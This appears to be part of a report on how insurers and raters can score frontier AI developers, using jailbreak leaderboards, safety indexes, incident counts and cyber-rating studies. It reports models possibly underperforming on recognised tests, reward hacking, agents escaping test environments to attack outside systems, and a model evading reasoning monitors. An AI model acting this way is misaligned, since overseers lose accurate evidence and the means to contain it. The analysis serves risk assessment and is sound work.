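AISI's test gives some support to OpenAI's cybersecurity findings. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both rated Critical, broke into the simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, never did. One test with a setup error can't confirm where the boundary should be, but the opposite results would have cast doubt on OpenAI's ratings.

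The evidence on biology is less consistent. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at one level of difficulty and slightly better at another. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed on them. OpenAI found more signs that this model detected when it was being tested, but that doesn't prove it underperformed deliberately.

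If models can detect when they are being tested, a low capability score is weaker evidence of safety. A rater could reasonably assume that a model near a threshold has crossed it until someone shows otherwise. Without this assumption, a developer could avoid a shortfall by testing its models poorly.

### Published measures of models

A rater doesn't have to rely only on the developer, because several organisations now test models from competing companies under the same conditions.

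FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, started on 29 July 2026, measures how well safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. It estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one.

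FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The results below come from its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

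The widely quoted "hundredfold" gap is between Grok and the two strongest models. The gap between Gemini and those two is at least fiftyfold. The figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, so nobody can say which of them is better protected. All four companies have since released newer models.

These costs can't be plugged into the multiplier, because making a model 50 times as expensive to break doesn't necessarily prevent 50 times as much harm, and $14,200 wouldn't stop a well-funded group. FAR.AI also assumes a low-effort attacker and warns that an expert could find many more vulnerabilities.

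The results work better as a minimum requirement. FAR.AI published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside the leaderboard. It lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, though a model that passes may still be insecure. Other developers already defend against all of these attacks in models on sale, so a developer whose model fails can't easily argue that the defence is impossible or too expensive.

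The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on 1 December 2026, measures how often models refuse requests that almost everyone would condemn. It combines four public sets of tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the index also measures how often a model answers harmless requests on similar subjects. The score combines the two rates and gives more weight to refusals.

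Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate filters. Omitting filters makes sense, because a criminal who downloads a model wouldn't install one. But the index then compares one company's model and filters with another company's model alone. A rater that already gives a developer points for its filters shouldn't also add the full index score.

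Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the same day, is more useful for assessing AI agents. Gray Swan and Nvidia recently added 12 of its 17 tests, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The reward hacking test uses 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, two Claude models had 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%. ITHome reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan also found that models' protection against chemical and biological misuse weakens when an attacker persists.

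Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model on CheatBench, at 11%, more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's test. The tests use different tasks, so neither rate measures how often the model would cheat at Larkfield. An insurer can use the rates to compare models on the same test, but not as probabilities of a loss.

Gray Swan has ties to the developers it judges. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that use Gray Swan's services. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI's model came first on reward hacking. That result may well be fair, given that Nvidia helped to build the tracker and still had the model easiest to hijack through prompt injection. Even so, an insurer should want another tester to reproduce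 the result before giving OpenAI a lower premium.

### A company with several models

These measures score individual models, but most developers sell more than one. Suppose Larkfield still sells two older models alongside its new one.

| Larkfield's model | Hazard | Share of use | Harm not prevented | Hazard × harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Standard | 4 | 70% | 10% | 0.4 |
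| Cheap | 3 | 20% | 60% | 1.8 |

Larkfield's score is 2.0 if the insurer counts only the worst model, 1.4 if it takes a simple average across models, 0.84 if it weights the average by use, and 0.4 if it counts only the most used model.

The simple average is the hardest to defend. Larkfield could halve its score, from 1.4 to 0.7, by releasing three harmless models with no demand, even if it kept selling the dangerous ones.

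For deliberate misuse, the developer's score should be based on its worst model, because an attacker can pick any model that is open to the public. An average can hide the risk of the cheap model, which isn't very capable but has such poor safeguards that it is almost as risky as the new one. FAR.AI makes a similar point about the whole industry, since an attacker refused by one developer's model can try another's.

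For ordinary mistakes, such as wrong medical advice, how widely a model is used matters more. A mistake in the standard model reaches seven times as many people as one in the new model. The insurer should estimate the loss from each model's mistakes and add up the losses, which gives heavily used models more weight.

For theft, the insurer should look at Larkfield's most capable model, even if it is unreleased. The insurer should also ignore the filters around the public service, because a thief wouldn't have to get past them.

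A developer's most used model is often not its most capable. OpenAI gave GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October 2026 but at first offered GPT-6.2 only to people on certain paid plans, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. A score based on OpenAI's most used model would therefore probably have left out GPT-6.2, its newest.

Scoring a developer by its worst model can penalize it for allowing more outside testing, because a developer that lets outsiders test ten models has more chances of a bad result than one that lets them test only one. The rater should list the models that nobody has tested and treat their hazards as unknown. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by keeping its worst model away from testers.

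### AI agents as a source of loss

A chatbot causes harm mostly through what people do with its answers, but an agent can cause harm directly because it runs programs and uses accounts and passwords. When a developer's own agents cause harm this way, the result looks much like an ordinary operational loss, such as one caused by an employee's mistake or a failed computer system.

Larkfield's agents might carry out 100,000 tasks a year. Suppose they take an unauthorised shortcut in one task out of 1,000, and one shortcut in 50 causes a loss, which costs $500,000 on average. That makes 100 shortcuts, two losses and an expected cost of $1 million a year, which is small for a company of Larkfield's size. The average could badly mislead an insurer, though, because one agent with access to the wrong password could cause a loss a hundred times as large.

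In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the controlled environment while looking for the answers and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ITHome. One cause was the models' tendency to pursue a high score by any means. A grid like Larkfield's would list the research computers as the element that failed, because they should have contained the agents whatever they tried. Since the victim was another company, a record of OpenAI's own losses would include little more than the cost of investigating and any compensation it paid.

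UNIAN reports that agents have also left test environments and attacked systems belonging to Australia's health ministry and US government departments. Before scoring these containment failures, an assessor has to find out who ran each test, because that determines whether the failure counts against the developer's own computers or against a supplier.

AISI's setup error shows that an outside tester can be the weak point. The error put the models further inside the simulated network than the researchers had planned, but it did no harm because AISI had kept the internet switched off for every run. If Larkfield's test contractor made the same mistake with the internet on, a model could reach real companies from computers that Larkfield doesn't control.

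eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Google DeepMind has outlined controls for advanced agents, including monitoring, limits on access and ways to block an agent's actions. Limits on access are probably the most dependable of these, since they work even if nobody notices that an agent is misbehaving. Monitoring can become less effective when the model changes. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An assessor should therefore retest a monitoring system after each new model, even if the system previously received full marks and the developer hasn't changed it.

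### Scoring one event for both model and company

Agent incidents are easy to count twice because the model and the company usually both contribute.

Suppose Larkfield's test contractor forgets to disconnect the internet during a test. An agent breaks into a logistics company to look for the answers, and Larkfield pays $4 million in compensation. This one mistake could reduce the total four times, because the insurer could lower the model's score for tendency and Larkfield's scores for containment, its contractor and past incidents.

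The insurer should first record the $4 million loss as one event, with the labels "agent" and "contractor". It also has to watch for two reports of the same event. For example, FAR.AI mentioned in July that an unnamed developer had disclosed the escape of an experimental model from its test environment. This may well have been the Hugging Face attack, so someone collecting incidents from the press could easily list it twice.

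The next step is to base the two scores on separate evidence. The model's score should come from repeated tests, and the company's from what the incident revealed about its controls. The insurer can learn little about the model's tendency to misbehave from one incident, because it doesn't know whether the agent misbehaved once in ten runs or once in a million. It can learn much more about the contractor, because the incident shows whether the contractor disconnected the internet.

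If the incident reveals behaviour that the tests missed, someone should add that behaviour to the tests and run them again. A worse result is then separate evidence about the model, so the insurer can lower both scores without counting the same fact twice. For example, the Hugging Face attack could affect OpenAI's containment score, while Gray Swan's 25 scenarios determine the reward hacking score.

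The same care applies to the multiplier. Suppose the insurer decides after the incident that Larkfield prevents only 75% of the harm instead of 80%. Larkfield's residual risk rises from 2.0 to 2.5. If the insurer also raises the hazard from 10 to 12 because the incident was alarming, the residual risk rises to 3.0, and the increase is twice as large. Raising the hazard is justified only if the agent did something the insurer hadn't known it could do.

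A developer may use a model that another developer built. If Penmoor uses Larkfield's agent to write code and the agent deletes a customer database, Penmoor bears the loss and should lose points for giving the agent permission to delete it. Larkfield's score should change only if tests show that its agent tends to delete things without being asked.

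## Whether ratings agree with each other and predict losses

Suppose the insurer avoids all these mistakes and gives Larkfield a score of 65. It can check the score by comparing it with other organisations' ratings of Larkfield, or by waiting to see whether developers with low scores lose more money than developers with high ones. The second test matters more to an insurer, but it takes years and needs actual losses, so most comparisons of ratings use only the first.

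### Agreement and shared evidence

Two raters may agree because both are right or because both believed the same false statement. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, tells ten raters that it logs every use of its model weights, but its logging system is broken. All ten could give it the same wrong score.

A small model shows how misleading agreement can be:

score = true quality + shared error + rater's own error

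Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across developers. Two raters work from the same documents, so they share an error with a variance of 1, and each also has its own error with a variance of 0.5. Two other raters gather their evidence separately, so they share no error, but each has its own error with a variance of 1.5. All these errors are unrelated to true quality and to each other.

All four raters are equally accurate, since each one's scores have a correlation of about 0.63 with true quality. The first two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while the correlation between the second two is only 0.4. An insurer would do better to average the second pair's scores than to choose the first pair because they agree more, since the second pair's errors partly cancel out. The second pair's average has a correlation of 0.76 with true quality, compared with 0.67 for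 the first pair's.

The published ratings of AI developers are closer to the first pair, because the Future of Life Institute uses evidence from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and all three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### How far the AI ratings agree

The ratings disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives them almost the same score, 21% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta, with scores of 2.01 and 1.32.

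Stelling and colleagues attribute this to SaferAI's narrower focus on written commitments. The other two raters also consider factors like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework includes concrete threat scenarios and fairly detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This probably explains most, but not all, of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's panel grades written frameworks separately, using SaferAI's criteria, and it gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel read newer documents, after Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta had added detail to its own. Either the revisions changed the ranking, or the panel judged similar text differently. Having both groups grade the same version would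 show which.

Different weights explain little of this disagreement. Google DeepMind has the better grade in all six of the institute's domains, so no set of domain weights could put Meta ahead. The two companies are effectively tied in SaferAI's ratings, where Meta leads by about a point and would fall behind if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter.

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's paper and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The table ranks these five among themselves and also shows the index's Winter 2025 edition, which is closer in date to SaferAI's scores. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed.

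| Company | SaferAI | Summer 2026 | Squared difference | Winter 2025 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 6 |

For n companies, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

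With five companies, the summer edition gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and the winter edition gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

A correlation of 0.9 is less impressive with only five companies, because 5 of the 120 possible orders would score at least 0.9, and 14 would score at least 0.7. The correlation rose between editions because Meta and xAI changed places in the Future of Life Institute's ranking; xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey. Most of the agreement also comes from the top two companies. Among the other three, the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is 0.5 for the summer edition and −0.5 for the winter one. The correlations therefore show little more than that both raters rank Anthropic and OpenAI above the other three.

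Ratings can also disagree because they use the same word for different things. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI and Google scored zero in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Yet the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave both a B- for information sharing, and only Anthropic scored higher. That grade covers matters such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), incident reports and voluntary commitments. Developers of open-weight models also score better on average than closed developers in the transparency index, but four of the bottom five companies in the AI Safety Index release open models.

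Raters themselves may have little faith in the exact figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

### Lessons from environmental and social ratings

Investors have compared ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for much longer. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, mainly for 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For governance alone, the average was only 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99.

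Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three sources.

| Source | Meaning | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies attach different importance to the same topic | 6% |

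To get these figures, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then estimated the formula that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings from its category scores. The formulas fitted the real ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, so they could be used to work out how much of the disagreement came from each source. The results were consistent when the researchers used a different set of categories, and when they used 2017 data that left out one of the agencies.

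Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement among ESG ratings. People who dislike a ranking often attack its weights because they are easy to see, but if AI ratings behave like ESG ratings, the insurer should first compare the evidence and scores behind each criterion. AI ratings may well not behave the same way, because Berg and colleagues studied hundreds of companies with established reporting habits, and the AI ratings cover only about a dozen companies.

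They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tends to give it high scores in every category. This halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since a reviewer who admires Anthropic's research might also grade its governance generously. Outsiders can't check this without the reviewers' individual grades.

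Credit agencies agree partly because they all estimate the chance that a borrower fails to pay. Raters of AI developers have no equivalent event to predict. SaferAI judges documents and Gray Swan counts successful attacks, so the two could disagree without either being wrong.

Ratings can be useful even when they disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are noisy but contain a real signal, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a single target to manipulate.

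### Cyber security ratings and later breaches

Cyber security is a better field for testing whether ratings predict losses, because thousands of organisations have ratings and many have suffered breaches. Most research on this question uses ratings from Bitsight, a company that scores organisations' security from the outside.

The most independent evidence comes from a study of American hospitals by two university researchers, although they needed Bitsight's data. In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, Choi and Johnson (2021) used 3,528 yearly observations of hospitals from 2014 to 2019. They combined Bitsight's ratings with breach records from the US health department to estimate how the chance of a breach varied with the rating. Hospitals with low ratings had a 14% to 33% probability of a breach, according to HIPAA Journal. To set a discount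 for good security, an insurer would also need the probability for well-rated hospitals with similar numbers of patients.

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* is a much larger study with less independent backing. It matched Bitsight's ratings to the insurance broker's own incident records. According to Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study*, it compared organisations that had suffered incidents with those that hadn't, using data on 365,000 organisations. Bitsight (2022) announced that the overall rating and 13 narrower measures were all correlated with incidents. Bitsight calls the study independent, but the company sells the ratings and so has an interest in the result.

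With 365,000 organisations in the sample, even a correlation of 0.004 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so significance is almost no guide to the correlation's size. An insurer would want to know how many more breaches badly rated organisations suffer, because a real but tiny difference wouldn't justify charging them more.

Marsh McLennan also studied specific security controls. InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls* lists a figure for each, including 2.23 for advanced monitoring of computers and other devices and 2.19 for prompt software patching. An underwriter should treat these figures as a rough ranking of importance and ask for the incident rates behind them before setting a price. The patching item is precise because it requires a company to fix a defined class of serious flaws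 within seven days of a patch's release.

These studies make it plausible that a security rating can predict breaches, at least to some degree, but they lend little support to ratings of AI developers' policies. Bitsight's measures include facts about the state of an organisation's systems, such as patching speed, open network ports and infected computers. Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's tests of models are more like these measures than SaferAI's reading of safety frameworks is. Cyber insurers no longer rely only on long annual questionnaires and now scan policyholders' systems continuously, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

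### Ratings and the incidents of 2026

For AI developers, a fair test has to use a rating from before the incidents it is supposed to predict. The Summer 2026 index is a poor choice for most of the year, because its evidence runs to 3 June and one of its new indicators covers past safety incidents. A company that had incidents in the spring would have lost points for them, and its score would then seem to predict incidents it already counted. The Winter 2025 edition is better because it came out in December and didn't have that indicator. Both editions put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three.

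The same three companies were involved in many of the year's known incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' suicides. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and a military strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of such a strike that he didn't know how the system had been used.

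This pattern could mean that a high rating predicts more trouble, but several other factors would produce it even if the highly rated companies were more careful.

One factor is the model's capability. A weaker model couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, however careless its developer was, and the government suspended Fable 5 because of national security concerns. To separate the effect of capability from that of carelessness, an analyst would have to compare developers whose models are similarly capable.

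Incident counts also depend on how much people use a model. Suppose people have 2 billion conversations a year with Larkfield's model, and 20 of them lead to serious incidents. Penmoor's model has 50 million conversations a year and 2 serious incidents. Larkfield has ten times as many incidents, but its rate is 10 per billion conversations, compared with 40 for Penmoor. A lender would care about the total and a customer about the rate. Few developers publish the figures outsiders need to calculate the rate.

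Testing also adds incidents, because a developer that runs more tests of dangerous capabilities has more chances for one to go wrong. OpenAI leads the summer index on risk assessment because it tests broadly and uses a variety of outside testers, but the Hugging Face attack happened during this kind of testing.

Incident counts also depend on how much each company discloses. If Larkfield has 10 incidents and reports 9, while Penmoor has 20 and reports 2, Larkfield looks far worse. The AI Safety Index strengthens this effect because one of its indicators covers companies' record of reporting serious incidents. A company that reports more of them can raise both its score and its count of known incidents. An analyst can reduce the problem by counting only events that someone else would have reported anyway, such as lawsuits and complaints from victims. Hospital breaches are easier to study because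 American law requires hospitals to report large ones.

The last explanation is that the ratings measure the wrong thing for this purpose. A written policy may have little effect on how often agents escape, and even good practice may matter less than the number of agents a company runs. All five explanations could be partly true.

### Why nine companies can't settle it

Suppose an analyst solved these problems and ranked the nine companies in the AI Safety Index by losses per user. The rank correlation between ratings and losses would have to be at least 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the analyst tested only whether better ratings go with smaller losses, the threshold would be 0.6. For the eight companies in the winter edition, the two-sided threshold is about 0.74.

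One company's bad luck can make the result of such a test insignificant. Suppose the order of nine companies' losses would have matched the order of their ratings exactly, with the best-rated company losing least, but that company has a disaster and loses the most. It drops eight places and each of the others moves up one. The sum of squared differences in rank is 64 + 8 = 72, and the rank correlation is 1 − 432/720 = 0.4, which is far from statistically significant.

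A modest relationship would probably go unnoticed. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of nine companies would find a significant result only about one time in seven. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 50 companies, and there aren't 50 frontier developers. Following the same nine for five years would help somewhat, but those 45 yearly results would contain much less information than results from 45 different companies, because a careless company tends to stay careless.

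The incidents of 2026 are too few to show whether the ratings work.

### What an insurer needs besides a score

An insurer can't set a premium from a score of 65 alone, because the score doesn't indicate how often losses will happen, how large they will be or whether many will happen together.

With enough loss history, an insurer could convert scores into expected losses. If 200 developers had scored between 60 and 70, and 10 of them had suffered losses within a year, averaging $30 million each, the expected annual loss for a developer in that group would be 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million. Nobody has data on 200 frontier developers, and the losses that insurers have paid are mostly secret.

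*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no published record of how claims had developed for any of the dedicated AI policies. Two of the main specialists, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been selling AI cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses on it.

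Public incident reports are a poor substitute for loss data. In a companion study, the same researchers matched the threats to 3,054 reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers' coverage had little relation to how often each threat was reported. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequently reported recent threat. A drifting model may cause expensive losses that never reach the press, so this mismatch doesn't prove that insurers have misjudged the risks.

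Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that standard AI benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Many leading models score close to the maximum, so the results barely distinguish one customer's risk from another's. Some models have also trained on the test material. A model that tests well can still misread an instruction or act inconsistently in actual use, and such failures lead to claims.

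Gallagher Re's criticism applies most strongly to tests of ability, such as the science and programming tests it cites. Tests of jailbreaks or reward hacking at least measure behaviour that could cause a loss, but nobody knows how many insurance claims to expect from a model with a reward hacking rate of 4.1%.

Restricted releases make the problem worse. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, most independent evaluators couldn't test it. Gallagher Re warns that if this becomes normal, insurers will price uncertainty instead of risk and charge more, cover less, or both.

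### When many customers rely on one model

The third thing an insurer needs is the hardest to get from any rating of a single company. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI models, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay somewhere near $10 million a year, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%. If instead all 1,000 businesses use Larkfield's model, and the losses happen only when a bad update breaks it for everyone, the expected cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

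Larkfield's score could be the same in both cases, and so could each customer's. The insurer could find the difference only in its own records, and only if it had asked all its policyholders which model they depend on.

According to Leung and colleagues, the one really new problem in insuring AI is that a model failure reaches every customer at once. Insurers can limit their losses from a hurricane by covering houses in different regions, but location makes no difference when a model fails. The maximum loss also grows with the number of customers, and no one would pay a premium high enough to cover it. None of the 26 products they studied publicly offers to cover losses that accumulate this way across many insurers' clients.

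They expect the first remedies to come from contracts and purchasing decisions. AI providers already promise to cover some of their customers' copyright claims, and a business can pay for a backup model. Larger arrangements would take longer. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a specified event occurs. But nobody has agreed on an event that closely tracks insured losses, since an eight-hour outage that does no harm to one customer might lose another its biggest contract. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, but there probably wouldn't be the political will for one until after a disaster.

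A second provider may also protect customers less than it seems. According to Risk & Insurance, Gallagher Re worries that narrow tests lead developers to make models that behave alike, and current tests don't measure whether models fail on the same inputs. If Larkfield's and Penmoor's models both misread the same kind of invoice, a business that switches between them still suffers the loss. A tester could easily check this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often they fail together. If each model fails on 1% of tasks and the failures are independent, both would fail on 0.01% of tasks. If both failed on 0.5% instead, the second model would be a much weaker backup.

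### Insurers as risk assessors

Despite these gaps, some people want insurers to do much of the work of assessing developers. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, unlike the publisher of a letter grade. Trout argues that this gives insurers a strong reason to inspect policyholders, demand safeguards and invest in safety research. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he finished the underlying research before joining and the company didn't fund it.

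He also thinks people make too much of the missing loss data, since every new risk starts without any. His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

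Reactors change slowly, however, and an insurer could inspect the same plant for decades, whereas Larkfield's model might change several times during a one-year policy. Trout accepts that this is the more serious difficulty and proposes adjusting prices in response to repeated attacks on live systems. He adds that even crude pricing can help. If premiums rise with a developer's size and the scale of its services, the developer pays more for taking more risk, although it gets no reward for being careful.

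Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose article Trout was answering, doubt that liability insurers' pricing will make AI companies safer. Insurance can also encourage recklessness, because an insured company bears less of the cost of its mistakes. And a liability insurer profits when fewer claims succeed, even if harm doesn't fall. After some cyber attacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

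Trout agrees that this happens and wants laws that force disclosure and make liability clearer. If a developer had to pay for certain catastrophes whether or not it was negligent, its insurer would gain less from hiding evidence and more from preventing those catastrophes.

To insure catastrophes, Trout favours a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together, with premiums based on each member's risk. Members would have a reason to watch each other closely, because they would all pay for any member's disaster. But nine members paying $50 million a year each would need about 22 years to save $10 billion, roughly the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyber attack.
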